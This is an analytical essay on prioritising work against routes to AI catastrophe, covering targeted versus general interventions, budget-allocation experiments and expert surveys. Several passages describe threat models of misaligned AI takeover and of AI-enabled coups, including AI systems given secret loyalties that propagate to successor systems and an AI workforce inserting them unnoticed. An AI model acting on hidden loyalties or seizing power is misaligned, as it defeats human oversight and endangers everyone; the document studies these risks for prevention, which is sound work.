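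### Targeted work and general work

If routes share causes, acting on those causes may be better than blocking one route. The table shows how much a 30% relative cut in risk adds to the chance of survival when it applies to every route or only to the largest. For simplicity, the routes within each world are independent.

| Stand-alone probabilities | General work: every route cut by 30% | Targeted work: one route cut by 30% |
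|---|---|---|
| 30%, 5% and 5% | 10.4 points | 8.1 points |
| Three routes of 14.2% | 9.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Two routes of 90% | 12.7 points | 2.7 points |

When one route dominates, targeted work achieves most of what general work does, so it needs to be only modestly more effective to achieve more. In the first row, general work would have to cut every route by about 24% to match a 30% cut to the largest. With three equal routes, cutting every route by 10% would be enough.

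General work does best when several routes are very likely, because cutting one route makes cutting the others worth more. People who partly believe in overdetermination therefore have an extra reason to favour general work. In the two-world example, cutting every route by 30% is worth 6.6 points, while cutting only the first route by 30% is worth 4.1. That gap is wider than in the milder world alone.

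The amount of general work available is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment because defences against malicious people differ greatly from defences against malicious AI systems. This suggests that much technical work will be targeted. Governance offers more scope for general work. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other. Their candidates include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before deployment, clarifying who is liable for harm, and making developers check who their customers are.

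But a measure that helps against every route may not help equally against each. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover, because institutions can no longer restrain a sufficiently powerful system that aims to disempower humanity once it is at large. Suppose a new law cuts each 5% route by 30% but the 30% route by only 10%. It would add 4.8 percentage points to the chance of survival, while a 30% cut to the dominant route alone would add 8.1.

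### How obedient AI could help someone seize power

The analysis so far assumes that blocking one route leaves the stand-alone probabilities of the others unchanged. Alignment may be an exception, because a person who wants to seize power with AI needs systems that do as they are told, and building such systems is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why obedient AI could be so dangerous. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that could replace these people and were loyal only to one leader would remove that check. The report also warns that the head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to the systems they helped to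 build, until secretly loyal AI was running an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack military equipment or design weapons.

These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a company's openly obedient AI workforce could insert the secret loyalties with no human employees around to notice. A plotter also would not need to control every weapon. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, drew on research showing that military plotters often succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. He argued that a tenth of an automated army would be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

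Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined whether particular alignment techniques would contribute to this kind of misuse. One technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Another, representation engineering, changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity. Both make a system more useful and controllable, but whoever controls the system can use either one to replace its goals with worse ones. The researchers concluded that some influential techniques probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, although they called the matter speculative.

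They rejected the stronger claim that alignment increases this risk by definition. An AI system aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest, and a capable system that firmly aimed to resist misuse might succeed. But developers also want to be able to correct a system's goals, and if they can, somebody else can change those goals too. Work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, seems less likely to have this side effect because it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the system's goals.

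The side effect would have to be very large to make blocking a dominant route harmful overall. In the example of 30%, 5% and 5%, suppose the large route is misaligned AI takeover and one of the small ones is human takeover. If human takeover stayed at 5%, blocking misaligned takeover would cut the total risk from 36.8% to 9.75%, a gain of 27.1 points. Blocking it would do net harm only if it raised human takeover above 33.5%. If human takeover doubled to 10%, the gain would still be 22.3 points, and if it quadrupled to 20%, the gain would be 12.8 points.

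When a route is only partly blocked, a smaller increase in another risk is enough to cancel the gain. Reducing misaligned takeover from 30% to 27% adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, but an increase in human takeover from 5% to about 9% would offset this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that some forms of partial alignment could make AI controllable enough to misuse while doing little to prevent misaligned takeover. Such work could well increase the risk of human takeover by enough to outweigh its benefit.

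Forethought also argues that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If it fails, people might still attempt a coup with AI that only seemed aligned, and the AI might then take power from them.

Spillover can also help. The report recommends auditing AI systems for hidden objectives and tightening security inside AI companies, mainly to catch secret loyalties to a person. An audit that can find those might also find goals that nobody intended. If work against human takeover also reduced misaligned takeover from 30% to 27%, the side benefit would be 2.7 points, nearly as large as the 3.3 points from blocking human takeover completely.

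Some proposals could reduce one risk but increase another. Merging all frontier development into one government project might end a reckless race, but it would give very few people control of the most capable systems. Forethought advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If centralising cut the chance of misaligned takeover from 30% to 20%, it would reduce the total risk as long as the chance of human takeover stayed below about 17%.

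### When some catastrophes are worse than others

Adding up probabilities treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against assuming that the future will have either nearly all of its possible value or nearly none. For instance, different groups might divide the future's resources, with some using them well and others badly. On that view, people should weight each route by how much value it would destroy. A permanent world dictatorship can count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives, but it need not be exactly as bad as extinction.

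People disagree about whether a human takeover or an AI takeover would be worse. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argued that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can monitor AI systems in training and try to reward only good behaviour. He also thought that the people most willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually callous, that some might be sadistic or vengeful, and that a human ruler might make huge mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid.

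The relevant comparison is between the people and AIs that would actually take over, not between an average person and an average AI. An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone badly wrong. Davidson replied that developers might have failed only to make the system accept human control, while still giving it roughly good values. He also conceded that future systems may get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity, with less emphasis on kindness, and that such systems might fill the future with things of little value to humans.

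Readers who discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong put more weight on that concession. One argued that neural networks trained by trial and error often acquire goals their trainers never wanted, and that we have no reason to expect those goals to make sense to people. The same reader thought AI was much more likely than a human to cause extinction, because most human desires involve other people and almost no capable human wants everyone else dead. The reader added that things might one day improve even under a terrible dictator. Another reader answered that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler with advanced AI could replace everybody with machines that were better company.

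The answer depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have kept some human values. If it is hard, AI takeover is more likely and worse. Neither side can point to a case of either kind of takeover, so it seems unwise to rest a decision on a precise ratio between the two.

A rough ratio is often enough, however, to decide whether to block a dominant route. The next table keeps the 30%, 5% and 5% example and gives the gain from blocking misaligned takeover in percentage points of misaligned takeover risk. It assumes that misaligned takeover would come before human takeover in any future where both would succeed, and that the third route is as harmful as misaligned takeover.

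| Harm of human takeover compared with misaligned takeover | Gain if human takeover stays at 5% | Gain if it rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Equally bad | 27.1 | 12.8 |
| Twice as bad | 25.6 | −3.7 |

Without spillover, a human takeover would have to be about 19 times as bad as a misaligned one before blocking the dominant route did net harm, so the ratio hardly matters. If blocking that route quadrupled the chance of human takeover, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.8. A person who shared Davidson's worry and expected large spillover would therefore have reason to doubt that the route should be blocked.

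### Whether a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover

The dispute about harm also affects work against human takeover, because a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover. Suppose a misaligned AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it and rule out an AI takeover for good. Preventing the human takeover would then avoid a certain loss of 10% but leave some chance of losing everything to an AI takeover. Prevention would be worthwhile if that chance was 5%, but would make the expected outcome worse if it was 30%.

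One reason to expect this protection from a human takeover is that it would end the race between AI developers in the ruler's country. If that country had a large lead, the ruler might also be able to stop the international race, but a close rival abroad would give the ruler a strong incentive to keep racing.

Most human takeovers may also occur in futures where AI would not have taken over anyway. Anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with great power, since few humans would be willing to supervise it on the plotter's behalf. If the AI then hands that power to the plotter, alignment was probably working. The coup would have replaced a future without any takeover, so preventing it would be worth nearly its full value.

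That inference fails if a misaligned AI finds it convenient to leave a human in charge for a while. A society that allowed such a coup would probably have neglected audits and security, which also protect against misaligned AI. If the chance of an AI takeover were still 25% after a human takeover, the expected loss would be 32.5% of the future's value. Preventing the human takeover would then be worthwhile even if doing so left a 30% chance of AI takeover.

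People who disagree about whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse can still agree on particular measures. An audit that detects both secret loyalties and unintended goals is worth having either way. The disagreement matters for measures that make a human takeover less likely but don't reduce the danger from misaligned AI, and it matters most for those that would increase it.

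## Experiments on how people divide money among several risks

A government or foundation can usually divide its budget among several routes to catastrophe, and spending reduces some risks more readily than others. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide such a budget and then tested whether people find it. The disasters in their experiments are abstract and not specific to AI, but the problem has the same form because humanity has to survive every one of them.

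### How to divide a budget

Write bᵢ for the baseline chance of surviving risk i if nobody spends anything on it, and vᵢ for the money spent on it. Its addressability, aᵢ, is how much each unit of money adds to the chance of surviving it. The model treats the risks as independent, so the chance S of surviving all of them is a product:

S = (b₁ + a₁v₁)(b₂ + a₂v₂) … (bₙ + aₙvₙ)

In the model, the aim is to make S as large as possible with a budget T that is too small to eliminate any risk.

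Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe multiply, the best project raises one of those chances by the largest factor, even if another project adds more percentage points. Elga and his co-authors give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, which leave a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles that to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to 9% more than doubles it, to 3.6%, although it adds only five percentage points instead of forty.

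The first money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio bᵢ/aᵢ. The researchers call this ratio the risk's complacency, because a high value means that the risk is either not very worrying or not very responsive to money. It equals the amount of money that would double the chance of surviving the risk, ignoring the ceiling at 100%. In the example, doubling the 4% chance would take 0.8 of the cost of its project, while doubling the 40% chance would take the full cost of the other project.

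Every unit spent on a risk raises its ratio by one unit, since a higher chance costs more to double. The best plan is to spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until it catches up with the next lowest, then on both equally, and so on until the money runs out. Water poured into a basin with an uneven floor behaves in the same way, filling the deepest part first. If k risks receive money, cᵢ is the ratio of risk i and c̄ is the average ratio of those k risks, then each of them should get

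vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

This is an equal share of the budget, adjusted for how far the risk's ratio is below or above the average. k is the largest number of risks that can be funded, starting from the lowest ratio, with the formula still giving the last one a positive amount.

### One large risk and two small ones

The earlier example had routes with stand-alone probabilities of 30%, 5% and 5%, so the baseline chances of surviving them are 70%, 95% and 95%. The table applies the formula to a budget of one unit.

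| Points added by spending the whole budget on the 30% risk | Points added by spending it all on one 5% risk | Best portion for the 30% risk | Best portion for each 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 61% | 19% |
| 2.9 | 4 | 7% | 46% |
| 2.8 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 (a tenth of the risk) | 0.5 (a tenth of the risk) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 (a fiftieth of the risk) | 0.5 (a tenth of the risk) | 100% | 0% |

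In the first row, every risk has an addressability of 0.04. The large risk has the lower ratio, 17.5 compared with 23.75 for each small one, so it gets the whole budget. It would keep getting all the money until it was as unlikely as the others, which would take more than six budgets of this size.

The ratios are equal when the large risk's addressability is about 74% of the small ones' (0.70/0.95). Above that level the large risk has priority, and below it the small ones do. The switch is abrupt, so the large risk should get the whole budget at 77% and none of it at 72%.

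A funder's mistake near the switching point barely lowers the chance of survival. With an addressability of 0.029, the best allocation adds 2.69 percentage points to that chance, and spending everything on the large risk would add 2.62.

But equal gains in percentage points, as in the first row, favor the small risks. If money cuts the same fraction of any risk, as in the fifth row, the large risk keeps its priority until it is about eight times as hard to reduce, the threshold found earlier.

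An even split also falls much further short of the best allocation when the budget can cut any one risk by a tenth. It then adds 1.1 points to the chance of survival, against 2.7 for the best allocation. When all three risks have an addressability of 0.04, an even split adds 3.0 points, against 3.6.

The model can also be extended to strict overdetermination, although Elga and his co-authors assume that every baseline chance of survival is above zero. Suppose two routes are each certain to cause catastrophe, and spending a whole budget on either one would give humanity a 4% chance of surviving it. Spending everything on one route achieves nothing, because the other still causes catastrophe. Splitting the budget equally gives a 2% chance of surviving each route, and so a 0.04% chance of surviving both. That chance is tiny, but it makes working on both routes the right response.

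### What participants did

Elga and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

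The researchers built 120 of these tasks from random numbers, choosing them so that the best allocations varied widely. Each participant did six, explained their choices in writing, and completed a catch trial to detect people who were not following the task. Of 1,199 recruits, 783 finished and passed, giving about 39 answers per task.

Participants gave more money to the risks that responded better to funding, and their average allocations had a correlation of 0.74 with the best ones. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

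The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal amounts. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, about that of a split into 68%, 22% and 10%, while the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, about that of a split into 50%, 30% and 20%.

Some of this evenness could come from averaging, since the researchers describe it as a bias in mean allocations. If half the participants put all their money on one risk and half put all of it on another, the mean would look like an even split, though no participant chose one.

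The evidence for the second mistake is stronger. The researchers fitted a simple rule in which people weigh the chance of survival and addressability separately instead of dividing one by the other. The weights that best matched the participants' allocations were 0.97 for the chance of survival and 2.39 for addressability, while matching the best allocations took weights of 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave the chance of survival only about 27% of the weight it deserved, compared with about 80% for addressability. Careless answers would probably have lowered both weights, so they don't easily explain such a large gap.

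Participants also had not made the mistake of adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them. Anyone doing that would have spent the whole budget on the most addressable risk, and the participants' choices did not fit that pattern.

A second experiment tested whether clearer wording would help. One new group read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of avoidance. This nearly gave them the answer, because the risk with the largest factor should get money first.

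Neither version helped. The new allocations closely resembled the old ones, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and their correlation with the best allocations was only 0.52 in both groups. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group given them failed the catch trial, compared with about a third in the other two groups. That left 492 of 1,203 participants in the group with the factors and 797 of 1,201 in the group without them.

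The researchers compared the average allocation per risk between groups and found no difference, but this test is uninformative because every allocation adds up to the whole budget, so the average is always a third. They also ran a regression designed for proportions that sum to one, and it found no significant effect of wording either.

Elga and his co-authors say the experiments should be repeated with policymakers before anyone draws firm conclusions about how societies choose. The participants were laypeople dividing imaginary money among unnamed disasters with no stated causes, and a concrete scenario might have changed their strategy.

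The researchers acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to assume each extra dollar helps as much as the last. Outside the laboratory, the first projects funded are often the best, which is a good reason to spread money, and participants may have brought that habit with them. Links between risks can be a reason not to spread it, however, if a small risk would do harm only where a larger one would too.

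### When people favour the worst risk

Earlier experiments found nearly the opposite mistake. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied situations in which success depends on meeting two independent requirements. Across nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people put too much effort into the requirement that was less likely to be met.

In the first experiment, participants could win a small bonus if two requirements were both met. With chances of 20% and 40%, for instance, they had an 8% chance of winning. By typing "ab" 45 times, they could raise either the 20% to 25% or the 40% to 50%. Both changes would lift the overall chance to 10%, so a consistent person would accept both offers or neither. Participants accepted 59% of offers to improve the less likely requirement and 49% of offers to improve the more likely one. In the second experiment, they still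 favoured the less likely requirement, even though improving the other would have helped more.

The last experiment put 67 managers in charge of a component for a self-driving car that needed both sensors and navigation software before a deadline. When they were offered two equally useful improvements, 87% chose to help the team that was less likely to finish.

Lewis and colleagues think that people judge an improvement by how much it does about the biggest obstacle, yet participants in the budget experiments neglected the biggest obstacle. One possible reason is that they had to divide money among three risks, which encourages an even split, whereas the bonus experiments offered one or two improvements to a single requirement. The addressabilities in the budget tasks also varied a great deal, which may have distracted participants from the chances of survival.

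Inattention might explain part of the difference, since the careless participants whom Lewis and his co-authors excluded slightly favoured the likelier requirement. But the budget experiments also excluded people who failed the catch trial. Nobody has yet given the same people both kinds of task.

If the format causes these mistakes, the same person could make both. A researcher choosing which danger to spend a career on faces a choice similar to the one in the bonus experiments and might overrate the most frightening route, while a foundation dividing its grants faces a choice similar to the one in the budget experiments and might give that route too little.

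As a remedy, Elga and his co-authors suggest that decision-makers choose among plans for the whole budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of comparing projects one by one. They did not test this, but the experiments on bonuses offer some evidence. Showing participants the overall chance of winning did not remove their bias, so labels alone may not be enough. But the bias weakened when participants chose between two complete lotteries instead of deciding which part of one lottery to improve, and that is closer to choosing between whole-budget plans.

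### Whether the effect matters when risks are small

When Elga presented the budget experiments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter he addressed as Vasco objected that their odds were far too pessimistic. The commenter was most likely Vasco Grilo, who writes regularly on the subject. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) had already questioned whether preventing near-term extinction would make a hugely valuable future much more likely.

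The commenter pointed to a sample task in which three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. He wondered whether trying to avoid catastrophe would make sense at such odds. The odds of survival were often low in the other tasks too. The researchers first drew random numbers in a way that gave each risk an average survival chance of about a third, then selected tasks to match their range of allocations.

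He put the real chance of surviving the near future at close to 100%. In that case, he argued, reductions in separate risks nearly add up, so the money should go wherever it removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar. In a later comment, he said that risks of 10% are low enough for this to work.

Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%, but it grows as the odds worsen. By his calculation, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, an extra percentage point on the first is worth about 24% more than one on the second. For a pessimist who puts those chances at 10% and 70%, an extra point on the first is worth seven times as much.

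The concession covers only one of the two mistakes. An even split is still wrong when all the risks are small and returns do not diminish, because the best plan is usually to spend everything on the most addressable risk. The size of a risk can also matter, even though multiplication makes almost no difference. If money cuts every risk by the same fraction, a 6% risk is about six times as good a target as a 1% risk.

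*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports another experiment, in which participants played up to 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of ending the game and wiping out their bonus. Every £0.02 they invested in a round halved that round's risk. If the three risk levels came up equally often, someone who never invested would have had only about a 0.2% chance of lasting all 100 rounds.

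Halving a 10% risk twice brings it down to 2.5%, so when enough money is at stake, the best strategy is to spend about four pence more on a 10% round than on a 2.5% round. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and they lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy. They faced one risk at a time and did not have to divide a fixed budget, but they still neglected the larger risks at levels the commenter considered low enough for simple addition.

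## Surveys of researchers on route shares and on where to add effort

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count how often each route leads to one. The nearest substitute is to ask researchers. Some surveys cover each route's share of the risk, while others cover how likely various harms are or where extra money should go. Answers about likelihood or funding can differ a great deal from answers about shares.

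### A 2020 survey of shares

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
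- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, turn on humanity once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Advances in AI cause or worsen a war between humans.
- People deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war.

Respondents took the catastrophe as given, so their answers are shares of the total risk. The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other".

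Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, called this surprising. Its author had expected war and misuse to rank above a sudden takeover, since people could do terrible things with AI before any system could take over. The post put the respondents' median estimate of the total risk at about 10%. At that level, a route's share nearly equals the fraction of risk that blocking it would remove.

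### How near-equal medians can hide dominant routes

Individual respondents may have thought one route dominated, even though the medians show no dominant route. For example, if six respondents each give 50% to a different route and 10% to each of the other five, every route has a median of 10%, although each respondent thinks one route is five times as likely as any other. The mean for every route is 16.7%, and the answers differ from it by an average of 11 percentage points.

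The real results resemble this example in several ways. The mean shares for the five scenarios were 15–18%, well above the medians, because a minority of respondents gave each scenario a much larger share. The average distance from the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. At least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario. 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which left at least 70% for their other three options.

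But opinion was less polarised than it could have been. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 points. Some respondents clearly thought one route was dominant, and others probably thought two or three were serious.

A funder who trusted all six people in the example equally would attribute about 17% of the risk to each option, so no route would dominate. If the funder then learned which of the six was right, the best target's share would triple to 50%. Such disagreement is therefore a reason to study which scenarios are likely before committing to one. Clarke and his co-authors drew a similar conclusion, but they acknowledged that the disagreement had persisted despite earlier attempts to resolve it, so progress might be hard.

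Averaging shares also gives too little weight to people who think catastrophe is likely. Suppose one respondent puts the total risk at 50% and attributes 80% of it to misaligned AI, while another puts it at 1% and attributes 20% to misaligned AI. Their average share is 50%, but their average total risk is 25.5%, of which misaligned AI accounts for 20.1 percentage points, or 79%. This could matter in practice, because Astral Codex Ten reported individual estimates of the total risk from 0.1% to 100%.

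The respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). They also worried slightly more about the dangers in their own field, with people in policy more concerned about war and misuse and technical researchers more concerned about AI with the wrong goals. The blog's author guessed from graphs that the gap was around 10% versus 15%.

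### Where one route ends and another begins

The first three scenarios all involve AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. The median respondent gave them a combined share of 50%, which makes misaligned AI dominant if it counts as one route, since war and misuse had medians of only 10% to 12.5%. If it counts as three routes, nothing is dominant. (The three separate medians add up to less than 38%, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians.)

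Treating a category as a route helps in deciding what to work on only if one programme of work could block it. A training method that reliably gave AI systems the intended goals might block all three scenarios and so remove about half of the risk. A test for hidden plans to seize power could catch the first two but might miss the third, in which systems may just do what their training rewarded. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report. A limit on how fast any one project increases its systems' capabilities might block only the first, removing about a sixth of the risk if the three are equally likely.

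The survey's misuse category, by contrast, combines routes that need different defenses. The blog's examples include terrorists who use AI to invent a bioweapon, a dictatorship that uses it to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop the terrorists but would do nothing about the other two, which are forms of human takeover.

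The category "other" had the largest median share, but nobody can design a programme to block it. Some respondents used it for scenarios that had never appeared in public. The survey's definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to cover harm from too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system would have prevented. When a reader pointed this out, the researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear, but they doubted that many respondents had thought of them.

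The survey is also old. By 2020, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since entering the field, although some may have done so only because they now thought other scenarios were more likely to happen first.

### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one caused by AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises their forecasts, which the institute collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, counting only people alive at the start of that period.

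They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

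If AI and other catastrophes are independent, preventing every AI catastrophe in the rapid scenario would cut the risk from 15% to about 5.6%. AI as a whole counts as a dominant cause in that scenario because removing it would eliminate more than 60% of the risk.

If AI's 2% is 30% of the total risk in the slow scenario, that total is a little under 7%. For someone who considers slow and rapid progress equally likely, AI then accounts for about 55% of the risk. This is higher than the average of its shares in the two scenarios, which is just under 50%, because most of the risk lies in the rapid scenario, where AI's share is larger.

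The experts' written explanations show that they had trouble separating the causes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other main dangers were substantial even without AI. If AI helped to start a nuclear war, for instance, the first group would be more likely to call the war an AI catastrophe, but keeping AI away from nuclear weapons would not prevent every nuclear war.

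The Forecasting Research Institute does not divide the 10% among misaligned AI, misuse and other routes. Its definition also fits some routes better than others. It would include a pandemic from which humanity later recovered, but not a permanent dictatorship that killed few people or an AI takeover that left most people alive.

Two other questions came closer to individual routes. One was about a much smaller disaster caused by AI, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this was 62% likely by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often traffic accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. But the most likely cause of a disaster this size may be very unlikely to cause one that kills 800 million people.

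The other question was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This suggests concern about the concentration of power, but the figure doesn't measure the risk of permanent human takeover, because a country can become authoritarian without AI and can later recover.

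### A survey that rated 24 risks separately

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided AI risk much more finely, into 24 risks, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years.

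They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no further steps against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | No further steps | Pragmatic steps | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
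| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

None of these risks stands out. The figures are not shares of the total risk, because experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those alone add up to at least 180%. It would also be wrong to treat the 18 as independent and infer at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

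The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so an AI system that helped somebody make a bioweapon could count both there and under weapons. "Competitive dynamics", the race between developers, is more a cause of other risks than a route in itself. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from a different group of between 34 and 163 people.

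More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, as did a financial loss of more than $100 billion or an outcome such as lasting authoritarian rule across the world. This fairly low threshold helps explain why these experts put single risks near 20% by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a chance of 1% or less to an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Saeri and his co-authors also caution that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

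Every expert did see the whole list when choosing the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power, with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk had only about twice the support expected by chance. But this question also concerned harm over the next five years. An expert who expected a misaligned takeover in the 2030s, and little harm from misalignment before then, would have had no reason to choose misalignment.

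In the right-hand column of the table, pragmatic steps cut these five risks by roughly 40–60% each, and by more percentage points where the risk was high to begin with. The researchers note that large risks have more room to fall. These estimates fit a separate assumption, that a given effort reduces a route by a fraction of its size. The support is loose because the experts may have imagined different policies for each risk, and nobody asked what those policies would cost.

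### Where attendees of a 2026 summit would add effort

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. One question, which did not mention AI, asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

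The organisers then asked whether the community that works on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various areas than they receive now. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Work on human takeover with the help of AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more resources. Work on how good the future will be, beyond mere survival, averaged +0.51, and work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

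That last figure is close to zero, and would have been about zero if four people had answered "more" instead of "less". It also combines respondents who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, with those who expected it later, who leaned clearly towards less. The first group also tended to see more danger overall, but the correlation between timelines and risk was only −0.25, too weak to explain much of the split.

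In the online discussion of the results, a commenter objected that the organisers had chosen many attendees for views they already shared, and had then given them widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. He conceded that the memos could have had some effect.

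The same commenter found the question confusing. Some respondents may have assumed that the total budget could grow and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed it was fixed, so that more for one area meant less for another. This makes it hard to say whether a score of −0.14 is really negative. The gap of 0.92 between human takeover and misaligned takeover is more informative, because it stays the same if a respondent raises every score by the same amount.

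Respondents also chose up to three types of work that they thought most needed significant extra resources. The most popular included advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Much of the work they preferred is not specific to one route, so their choices are weak evidence of which route they thought most dangerous.

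### Why a dominant route can deserve less of the next dollar

A respondent could believe that misaligned AI takeover carries most of the risk and still favor spending less on it. Returns to spending usually diminish, so the next million may reduce risk less on a route that already gets a lot of money than on a smaller route that gets hardly any.

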